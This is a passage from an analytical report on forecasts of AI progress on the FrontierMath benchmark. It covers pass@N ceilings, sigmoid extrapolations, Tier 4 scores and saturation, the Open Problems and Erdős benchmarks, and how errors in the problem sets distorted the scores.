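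Burnham checked the GPT-5 result by drawing ten problems that no model had solved and giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems were solvable with more attempts, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of them had been solvable in 100 attempts, a draw of ten would still have included no solvable problems about one time in eighteen.

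Burnham also pointed out that even many runs cannot distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it would solve very rarely. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once. He would still count such a problem as within reach.

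### From 57% to a cap of 70%

Burnham then combined the results of all 127 runs Epoch AI had. They included 52 runs of various models from its public results, 20 of o4-mini and one of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once.

The models mostly solved the same problems. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved.

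To estimate how far more runs could raise the total, he added the expected gains for each model:

| Source of solved problems | Points added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All 127 existing runs | | 57% |
| More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | 7 | 64% |
| More runs of all other models | 6 | 70% |

The last 6 points are a guess, borrowed from the estimate for ChatGPT Agent. Burnham also assumed that no two models would add the same problem to the total, which probably makes it too high. He therefore considered 70% a generous limit.

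But the limit depends heavily on how the gains shrink. Burnham assumed that they fall by a fixed amount, about one point per doubling, though they could equally fall by a fixed proportion. GPT-5's gains shrank by about 27% per doubling on average, and at that rate its score would level off at about 50%, close to his estimate. ChatGPT Agent's gains shrank by only about 17% per doubling, so its score would level off at about 69% instead of 55%. With these figures, the sum in the table comes to about 100%, a perfect score, so it sets no lower limit. Burnham called this part of his study guesswork and acknowledged that pass@N might keep growing very slowly without limit.

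He had also planned to use GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but a software bug caused all 32 runs to use medium. In Epoch AI's standard test, the high setting scored 27% and medium scored 25%, so he thought the limit for high might be a few points higher.

### Did later models solve the same problems?

Burnham suggested watching whether future gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or from problems that no model had solved, which would mean an advance in ability. Total scores on Tiers 1–3 do not show which happened, because both later records on the original set were below 57%.

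Results on Tier 4 are more informative. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had together solved 13 of the 48 private problems before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro. The best single score had been 19%, or nine problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four new ones, for a total of 15.

GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems, only one of which no model had solved before. Another version of GPT-5.4 had just solved a different problem for the first time. After these tests, Epoch AI counted 20 problems solved by any model, so models must have solved 18 before them, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those 18.

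| New model | Previous best score | Solved by any model before | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 15 | 18 | 18 |

In both cases, the number of problems that at least one model had solved was a good forecast of the next record. Two cases on a small set of problems are limited evidence, and the method doesn't predict when the next record will be set. It also cannot predict how many new problems a stronger model will solve once it can reliably solve the old ones.

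### The curve that reached 70%

Forecasting a date requires an assumption about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, obtained one by fitting a curve to past scores. Epoch AI collected published results and kept only models that had plausibly been the best when they came out. It then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to their scores over time:

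score = 1 / (1 + e^−(at + b))

Here t is the date, a determines how steeply the curve rises and b determines when. The curve rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens as it approaches 100%. Going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 40% to 60%, or from 80% to 90%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used the same type of curve for benchmarks in programming, hacking and machine learning research.

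According to Burnham, the curve reached 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The report itself concluded that such benchmarks "could be solved as early as 2027 on current trends". Burnham found the 70% believable because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once, so a model could get most of the way to 70% just by solving those problems reliably.

The curve uses only dates and scores, so it works only if the combined effect of computing power, training data and new methods continues at the same pace. Epoch AI expected the computing power used for training to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, but warned that breakthroughs such as reasoning models are hard to predict. The curve's 90% prediction interval accounted for the scatter of past scores around it and the uncertainty of the fit, but Epoch AI said the full uncertainty was larger.

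### Checking the curve against both problem sets

Burnham gave a six-month window instead of a date, so many curves fit the forecast. The slowest starts at 29%, the best score on 17 October 2025, and reaches 70% on 30 June 2026. The table compares this curve with the best scores on the original problems. The score for May comes from Polymarket's summary of its 90% contract.

| Date | Slowest compatible curve | Best score, original set |
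|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | 29% | 29% |
| 31 December 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| March 2026 | 51–56% | 50% |
| May 2026 | 61–66% | About 52% |

Scores kept up with the slowest curve until the end of the year and were slightly behind it in March. They hardly rose after that, and in May, with less than two months left, the best score was 18 points short of 70%.

One likely reason is that the curve was fitted as if 100% were achievable. Epoch AI knew that errors in a benchmark can make a perfect score impossible, but expected them to barely affect the fit because most past scores were well below any such limit. That is reasonable for the early part of the curve, but less so for a forecast of 70% on a set in which Epoch AI later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

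The corrected set gives the opposite result. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's standard test at maximum reasoning effort, so a model had passed 70% before the end of June. This does not fully confirm the forecast, because an earlier model might already have scored above 70% on the corrected problems before 2026.

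The curve also came from scores on the original problems, and there is no simple way to transfer it to the corrected ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a test, including its rules and the way results from different versions are joined. His example comes from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Across seven systems with results on two versions of METR's test, a doubling on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one, so multiplying all the old results by the same number would not have converted them correctly.

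Forecasters could make a similar comparison for FrontierMath by fitting a new curve to scores on the corrected problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI has added these scores for some earlier models. The new curve would show whether progress was steady but hidden by errors in the original problems, or whether models improved unusually quickly in spring 2026.

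### Why a curve could not help at launch

Nobody could have fitted a useful curve to FrontierMath scores in November 2024. A sigmoid has two unknowns, its steepness and its timing, but the launch results amounted to a single point near zero. A curve that reached 90% in 2025 would have fitted that point as well as one that reached 90% in 2040.

It is also hard to tell how good a model is from a score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Small differences in luck have a large effect on a sigmoid fitted to scores this low. On a set of 290 problems, solving five instead of one shifts the curve twice as much as scoring 60% instead of 40%.

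Extrapolating from two scores was also unreliable. A sigmoid through 2% at launch and OpenAI's 25.2% for o3, 42 days later, would have reached 90% in early February 2025. By April, a forecaster could have replaced OpenAI's figure with Epoch AI's 19% for o4-mini. The sigmoid would then have reached 92% at the end of the year, and a straight line through the same two points would have reached 46%. The straight line would have been only five points too high, but a forecaster could not have known from the two scores that it was the better choice. *AI in 2030* says its method works best once scores have reached the middle of the range, and the best FrontierMath scores got there only towards the end of 2025.

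The other methods would not have helped much either. Ho's argument depends on each tier's share of the problems, and the first shares Epoch AI announced describe the benchmark as of 26 November 2024, 18 days after the launch. Even with those shares, a forecaster would have had to guess when models would master graduate-level mathematics. Burnham's count would have found at most a few solved problems and missed the improvement that came with o3.

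*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes getting around the shortage of scores by combining results from many benchmarks into one measure of ability. It extends the trend in that measure and can then convert the result into a score on a single benchmark. Easier tests can show that models are improving while their FrontierMath scores are still zero. But the conversion requires knowing how hard FrontierMath is compared with the other tests, and the launch scores showed only that it was too hard for the models. By the time Ajeya Cotra used a similar method for her 2026 forecast, there were enough scores to make the conversion.

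### Comparison with the survey and the markets

For the best score of 2025, Ho did no better than people without his access to the data:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Made in | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents after o3 | December 2024 – January 2025 | About 51% | 40.7% |
| Metaculus median | February 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Ho | May 2025 | Clearly above 50% | 40.7% |

His forecast missed by about as much as that of the later survey respondents, who answered at least four months before he did. The survey's overall median of 40% was much closer, but only because it combined forecasts from before and after o3.

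The fitted curve did better than traders over a short period. Any sigmoid that rose from 29% in mid-October to 70% at the end of June would have passed 40% by the end of December, and one that reached 70% at the end of March would have been at about 47% by the end of the year. On 29 October, Manifold traders gave a 73% chance to a final score below 40% because they expected progress to slow down, but it did not.

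For 2026, the comparison depends on the problem set. In July 2025, the two forecasts agreed: traders on Manifold considered 2026 the most likely year for a score of 80%, and the slowest compatible curve reaches that level in September 2026. But by November 2025, traders in another Manifold market gave only a 34% chance to a score above 85% before 2027, while the same curve passes 85% in early November 2026. Claude Fable 5's score on the corrected set supports the curve, but the best known scores on the original set support the traders.

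## How long did Tier 4 last, and what came after it?

Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Epoch AI released it on 11 July 2025, when the best model solved 3 of the 48 private problems. By 12 September 2026, AI models had solved every problem in the corrected set at least once. By then, Epoch AI had also begun testing models on questions that no mathematician had answered. Those tests are closer than FrontierMath scores to the research without human help that Tao and Borcherds forecast. AI has answered only a few of the questions so far.

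### How Epoch AI made Tier 4

By April 2025, o4-mini could solve around a fifth of the problems in Tiers 1–3. Elliot Glazer then turned to a fourth tier that would challenge even academic mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Epoch AI intended the new set to measure progress towards AI that can do research on its own. Professors and postdocs designed most of the problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), each author spent some weeks on a short research project in their own field, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check.

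Epoch AI completed the set at a two-day symposium in Berkeley in May 2025, attended by 30 mathematicians. It asked each of them to bring a problem that required a technique from their own research, and to work with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make it harder for AI. Scientific American reports that they worked in groups of six, trying to write problems that o4-mini could not solve. Authors earned $7,500 for each one.

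Ken Ono, a number theorist who was one of the judges, gave o4-mini a question that he considered a good PhD-level problem. It spent two minutes on the relevant literature, worked on a simpler version and gave a correct solution after about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

Choosing problems that a particular model failed to solve lowers that model's first score. If o4-mini solves a problem in one attempt out of five, and the organisers test each problem once, that problem has an 80% chance of getting into the set. A later run may then solve it even though the model has not improved. This may explain a small part of the rise from the launch score.

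The judges also had to make a kind of forecast when they awarded a prize for the best problem, because one criterion was how long they expected a problem to resist AI. They only had to compare problems with each other, not predict a date or a score.

### What people expected

Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. People now mock this sentence, as 量子位 notes, but it was heavily hedged. "Some" could mean two problems out of 50, and "might" could mean a probability of 5% or 80%. If Epoch AI meant a 5% chance that at least one problem would last twenty years, its Brier score is 0.0025, which is excellent. If it meant 80%, the score is 0.64.

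The sentence also referred only to the hardest problems. A benchmark score can reach 90% while a few problems remain unsolved, so someone who believed the sentence could still have expected high scores by 2026. But it did suggest that the last problem would be solved much later than it was.

In October, Manifold traders considered 10% to 20% the most likely range for the best score of 2025. The best score was 19%, or nine problems, and one more problem would have put it in the next range.

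The following year went much less as they expected. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* asks about the best score by the end of 2026:

| Best Tier 4 score of 2026 | 23 February (24 traders) | 9 May (33 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 5% | 4% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

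On both dates, the median forecast was between 60% and 70%. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected set falls in the top band, which traders gave a 4% chance. If the corrected set does not count, the highest known score is 48%, in a band that traders gave an 8% chance in May. Someone could still test a newer model on the original problems before the end of the year.

A similar Metaculus question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, had 143 forecasters and covered results before September 2026. Metaculus settled the parts about three other benchmarks but annulled the Tier 4 part, so forecasters received no score for it. The June change of problem set is a likely reason.

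### The scores

The table lists the main changes in the best score. Each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points on the original set and 2.4 on the corrected one.

| Date | System | Score | Problems solved | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 6% | 3 of 48 | Launch result |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | By hand in the web app, then in Epoch AI's scaffold |
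| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | Epoch AI's scaffold |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | By hand on the ChatGPT website |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | By Epoch AI, before release |
| First half of 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 | Google DeepMind's system of several agents |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | Epoch AI's scaffold, maximum effort |
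| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | By OpenAI, best result at any effort setting |

The last two rows are for the corrected set, so the jump from 48% to 88% is not all due to better models. Progress was still fast. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the original set in early 2026, which means it solved at most four problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the corrected problems in June.

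Tier 4 lasted less time than the easier tiers because models were already much better when it came out. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same on Tier 4 as on the easier tiers. FrontierMath had launched 19 months earlier, and Tier 4 only 11 months earlier.

Published scores for the same model sometimes differ by about one problem. 量子位 puts the best launch score at about 5%, which may refer to the corrected set of 41 problems, since 2 out of 41 is 4.9% and no whole number out of 48 gives exactly 5%. The same article gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% (37 problems), while OpenAI lists it at 87.8% (36 problems). GPT-5 Pro's 13% is the score first published. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had wrongly rejected one of that model's answers, and a seventh solved problem would raise the score to 15%.

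### Different tools and budgets

The systems in the table were not all tested under the same conditions. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy by hand in their web apps, where the models could search the web and run code. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems and Deep Think solved five, but Epoch AI said the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro again solved six in the standard scaffold, so web search did not raise its score in that comparison.

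GPT-5.2 Pro's record also came from a manual test. The connection between OpenAI's servers and Epoch AI's scaffold kept timing out, so Epoch AI entered the problems on the ChatGPT website. The previous record was 19%, set by Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI says three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts never completed because of server errors, even after at least ten retries, and counted as wrong. The model could have scored up to 25% if those attempts had completed.

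The share of problems solved also depended on the number of runs. Epoch AI ran the standard version of GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 ten more times at its highest reasoning setting. It solved 38% of the problems at least once, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run.

The AI co-mathematician (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) organises several copies of Google's commercially available Gemini models, which received no special training. A coordinating agent divides a project into parallel strands and assigns each to another agent, which can use helper agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Other agents review the results. The system can also run many computations at once on separate machines. By contrast, Epoch AI's scaffold limits each piece of Python code to 30 seconds and makes a model submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens.

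The 48% is therefore a score for Gemini and this organisation together, and it cannot show how much a single Gemini model would have solved. Zheng and colleagues built the system to help mathematicians with research. It solved five more problems than GPT-5.4 Pro, a gap that chance could explain on a set this small.

### Did access to the problems help OpenAI?

OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. This makes the Tier 4 comparison a stricter test than the one on Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI had the statements of all the problems.

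| Model | Problems OpenAI had | Problems held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained them on the answers. Epoch AI says GPT-5.4 Pro's difference is not statistically significant. If the two groups of problems were equally hard for the model, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

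The held-out problems may be easier for AI, since two models showed the same pattern. If so, the comparison could hide a modest advantage on the other 28. GPT-6 Astra's result is more convincing because the model failed on only one problem in total. Epoch AI removed seven problems in June 2026, so even if all seven were held-out problems, at least 13 of that group remained and Astra must have solved at least 12. This assumes that Epoch AI continued to keep them from OpenAI.

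### The last unsolved problem

The number of problems solved by at least one model rose more steadily than the best score, from 3 at launch to 9 in October 2025 and 20 in March 2026. By September, models had solved all but one problem in the corrected set.

GPT-6 Astra solved it, and Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, 量子位 reports. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called this the "end of one era, start of another" in a comment included in OpenAI's announcement of the model. Astra got one problem wrong in the test OpenAI reported, but every problem had been solved by at least one AI model.

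Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each previously solved one of his problems with numerical shortcuts he did not intend. This time the solution was fairly close to his own, and he said he now found it hard to be surprised.

Joel Hass, another Tier 4 author, works on geometry and topology. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved his problem, he proposed a harder version, and Epoch AI reports that the model solved that too.

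### Open Problems

At the Berkeley symposium, the mathematicians had already discussed a "tier five" of questions that even the best of them could not answer. Epoch AI launched a similar set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, on 27 January 2026. It began with 14 questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. Because there are no known answers to compare an AI's answer with, each question comes with a program that checks whether a proposed answer works.

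One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have the symmetry described by the group M₂₃. Such a polynomial was extremely hard to find but is quick to check. Most research questions can't be checked as quickly, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI acknowledged that AI might be unusually good at problems that a program can check.

The contributors rated each problem as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of solving it. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though they warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. Some problems may have no solution of the required form. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites an estimate that 10–40% of them are unsolvable.

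GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think made little progress on the first 14 problems. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none in Epoch AI's first test, but Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used it to obtain a solution to one in March 2026. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published that problem as a conjecture in 2019, and Brian had tried several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own scaffold.

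Forecasters expected slow progress at this stage. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters predicted the total on 1 May. They gave about a 63% chance to one or fewer problems, 29% to two, and 8% to more than two. The correct answer was one or fewer.

Epoch AI later changed its mind about the importance of the March result. It had rated Brian's problem as moderately interesting, but removed it on 31 July after deciding in hindsight that the problem did not meet the minimum standard. It had removed another problem on 5 March for a similar reason, and an AI had produced a solution to that one too. These decisions may be right, but they weaken a benchmark meant to settle each problem's importance before AI solved it.

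By the end of July, Epoch AI had expanded the set to 50 problems. Two notable solutions followed in August, and Epoch AI had to decide who deserved the credit:

- **The M₂₃ polynomial:** Epoch AI had listed this as a potential major advance. A team of people working with AI solved it, but one member said that it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans.
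- **The Hadamard matrix of order 668:** This is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. An Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI.

On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was essential but did not work autonomously. Epoch AI recommends counting these cases as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories. But they should not count in a forecast about research without human help.

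Open Problems is also a poor guide to how often AI fails, because anyone may try a problem and Epoch AI stopped showing failed attempts on the website in June 2026. In its own, more regular tests, Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with web search. It adds a solution to the official total only after a mathematician has confirmed it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

### FrontierMath Erdős

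Terence Tao complained in his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that most evidence about AI and research came from uncontrolled conditions. He said companies announced successes but not failures, and often did not disclose the costs or the amount of human guidance. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, addresses much of this.

It uses questions posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which lets a computer check the whole argument. The AI works without human guidance or internet access, and has one attempt with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

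Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. It disproved one about colouring infinite networks, at a cost of $218, and proved one about prime factors, for $247. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none, although Claude Fable 5 had solved 88% of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes breakthroughs like Astra's as "real but still fairly uncommon".

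Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this result did not count. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the test used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra therefore had nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded the result because it had cost $405.

The excluded result settled a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers if every selection from the set has a different total. For n = 4, the sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both work. Erdős conjectured that the ratio of the largest number to 2ⁿ can never fall below some fixed positive value. This ratio is 0.5 for the first set and about 0.44 for the second, and the best previous construction had brought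 it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as close to zero as one likes, although the proof doesn't indicate how large the set must be.

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. In all, it settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
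| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per counted solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture settled. More attempts helped with a few problems, but 172 attempts at 56 of the others produced nothing. The results suggest that the conjectures differ greatly in difficulty for Astra, which settles two every time and may be unable to settle many of the others.

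The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability because the model must find a proof and also write it in Lean, including any known theorems it needs that Lean's library lacks. For one earlier AI result on an Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

### Has AI done research without human help?

Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three to four years of November 2024. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years. Tier 4 could not test either forecast because mathematicians had already answered its questions.

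The first strong evidence against Tao's expectation came after 18 months. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt calling the result "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". OpenAI had consulted Litt to check the proof, which people rewrote for clarity.

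The same article objects that OpenAI did not show that older models would have failed. A mathematician later got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the result, though with the advantage that the answer was known by then. Still, this suggests that AI may have been capable of such work somewhat before anyone asked the right question. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a similar observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable could also prove one of the results OpenAI announced in August in an ordinary chat.

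Epoch AI concluded in July that AI had already made significant autonomous contributions to mathematics. The Erdős benchmark then gave better evidence because its rules, failures and costs are public. If "research" means settling an important question someone else posed, AI did it without human guidance within 22 months of Tao's interview, so Tao was too cautious.

But Epoch AI had asked about systems that discover new theorems as well as prove them. Bloom chose the conjectures for the Erdős benchmark, and each came with an exact statement in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite Litt, who has found that discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. If the forecast requires discovery as well as proof, it is still open until at least November 2027.

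The newest claims are bigger but harder to assess. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. The word "helped" leaves it unclear how much of the work Astra did. In October, Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. OpenAI did this work internally, so Tao's complaints about unreported failures and human guidance apply here too.

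Testing Borcherds's forecast requires comparing AI with people, which is hard to do with open problems. Astra's 3% on the Erdős benchmark does not show that it is worse than people, because Bloom chose only conjectures that people had not solved, so the human score started at zero. A fairer comparison would count how many of the 68 conjectures people settle without AI over the next few years.

Disclosures in mathematics preprints are a rough measure of how much research AI does now. In August 2026, mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new preprints, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI. They credited it with a substantial research contribution in only 6%. Some may not mention their use of AI, but even if the true share were several times 6%, people would still be doing most of the research.

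## How much did faulty problems distort the comparison?

Errors in the original problems made models look much weaker than they were. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored about 40% on the original Tiers 1–3 and 67% on the corrected version. The correction accounts for more than half of the rise in the best score between December 2025 and June 2026. Because of the errors, probably no model could have scored 85% on the original set.

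### From 5% to 42%

The first estimate came from a second review of only 35 problems, which Glazer and colleagues described in the technical paper on FrontierMath. The reviewers found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Two out of 35 is 5.7%, close to the 1 in 20 in the launch announcement, so the announced figure may have counted only the wrong answers. Also counting the six problems with missing assumptions would have raised it to 23%.

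A missing assumption can distort a score as much as an error in the answer key. Suppose a problem asks how many ways there are to paint each face of a cube black or white. The author counts two colourings as the same if rotating the cube turns one into the other, and gets 10. If the problem doesn't mention rotations, the right answer to the question as written is 64, and a model that gives it scores 0.

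The reviewers must also have overlooked many errors. They drew their sample from an early version with 119 problems, and Epoch AI later added 181 more to complete Tiers 1–3. If only 5% of the early problems had errors, about two-thirds of the later ones would need to have errors to reach the total Epoch AI eventually found, which is hard to believe. Checking a problem properly can take a specialist days, and according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), reviewers can miss a mistake in a boundary condition for a long time when a problem is this difficult.

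In October 2025, Epoch AI said it had originally estimated that 7% of the problems had fatal ambiguities in their statements or faults in their answer keys or answer-checking scripts. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected the statement of one of its ten public problems from Tiers 1–3, almost eleven months after completing the set. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as originally written, 281,718,171,540.

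### What the 2026 review changed

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Polymarket attributed the flags to GPT-5.5 in its summary, but Epoch AI did not name a model or describe the procedure in detail in its notice.

The human review took about a month, and the final number of errors was higher than the number of flags had suggested. These are the changes that Epoch AI lists for 12 June:

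| Tiers | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors addressed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical", which suggests that most of them affected the marking but not the main mathematical idea of the problem.

Removing problems can by itself raise a score, especially on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 original private problems, or 38%. If it had failed all seven that Epoch AI later removed, the same 18 solutions would make up 44% of the remaining 41.

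An AI-assisted review may also find some errors more easily than others, because a model is more likely to flag a problem when its answer differs from the author's. If both make the same mistake, their answers match and the error may go unnoticed. The review would then mostly fix errors that had lowered models' scores and miss those that had raised them. Human reviewers can reject incorrect flags, but they may never look closely at a problem that the AI did not flag.

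The scores since June limit how many serious errors can remain. Claude Fable 5 matched the answer key on 87% of the corrected Tiers 1–3 problems, so at most 13% of them can have an answer that no model could match. Models have matched the key at least once on every private Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists no corrections since the June update.

### The highest possible score on the original set

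Here, a problem is sound if correct mathematics leads to the answer in the key, and faulty if it does not. If a share f of the problems is faulty, a perfect solver scores 1 − f, because its answers match the key on every sound problem and on no faulty one. A model that solves a share s of the sound problems and is marked wrong on the faulty ones scores s × (1 − f).

The table applies this to each estimate. The last column shows what share of the sound problems a model must have solved to score 40.7%, the best result of 2025.

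| Estimate | Faulty share | Perfect solver's score | Sound problems solved at a score of 40.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2024 | 5% | 95% | 43% |
| Original estimate, as given in October 2025 | 7% | 93% | 44% |
| Cautious assumption, October 2025 | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| Flags, May 2026 | One third | 67% | 61% |
| Errors addressed, June 2026 | 42% | 58% | 70% |

With an error rate of 10%, a score above 85% on the original Tiers 1–3 was difficult but possible. With a third of the problems faulty, only about 193 of the 290 private problems were sound, and a score above 85% required 247 correct answers. Even a model that solved every sound problem would have had to match the wrong answer on 54 of the 97 faulty ones. Manifold traders at times gave a score above 85% before 2027 a chance of more than 60%, but such a score was therefore probably impossible unless corrected problems counted.

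This calculation is weakest in assuming that no faulty problem could earn a model a point. A model might give the intended answer despite a missing assumption, or make the same mistake as the problem's author. Some corrections may not have changed the answer, and some problems flagged in May might not have been faulty.

Models seem to have earned points on some faulty problems by matching the answer key. By October 2025, they had solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once. The June update left 162 to 172 of those 290 unchanged, depending on how many of the ten public problems Epoch AI also corrected. If only the unchanged problems could earn points, models would have already solved nearly all of them by October 2025, which seems less likely.

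The highest possible score was therefore probably above 57%, which is roughly what it would be if no model could get credit for any problem that Epoch AI changed or removed in Tiers 1–3. But it would have to be far higher for a score of 85% to be possible. The highest known score on the original Tiers 1–3 is about 52%.

### The same models on both sets

GPT-5.2 allows the best comparison between the original and corrected problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that the model solved 40.3% of the original Tiers 1–3, or 117 problems, one fewer than the 118 in the official result for 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports 67% on the corrected problems, or about 191 out of 285. The model came out after Epoch AI had raised its token limit, so that change does not explain the difference.

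Removing five problems accounts for less than one of the 27 points. If GPT-5.2 did equally well on the unchanged problems both times, it gained the rest by solving about 74 of the 123 corrected problems that it had previously failed.

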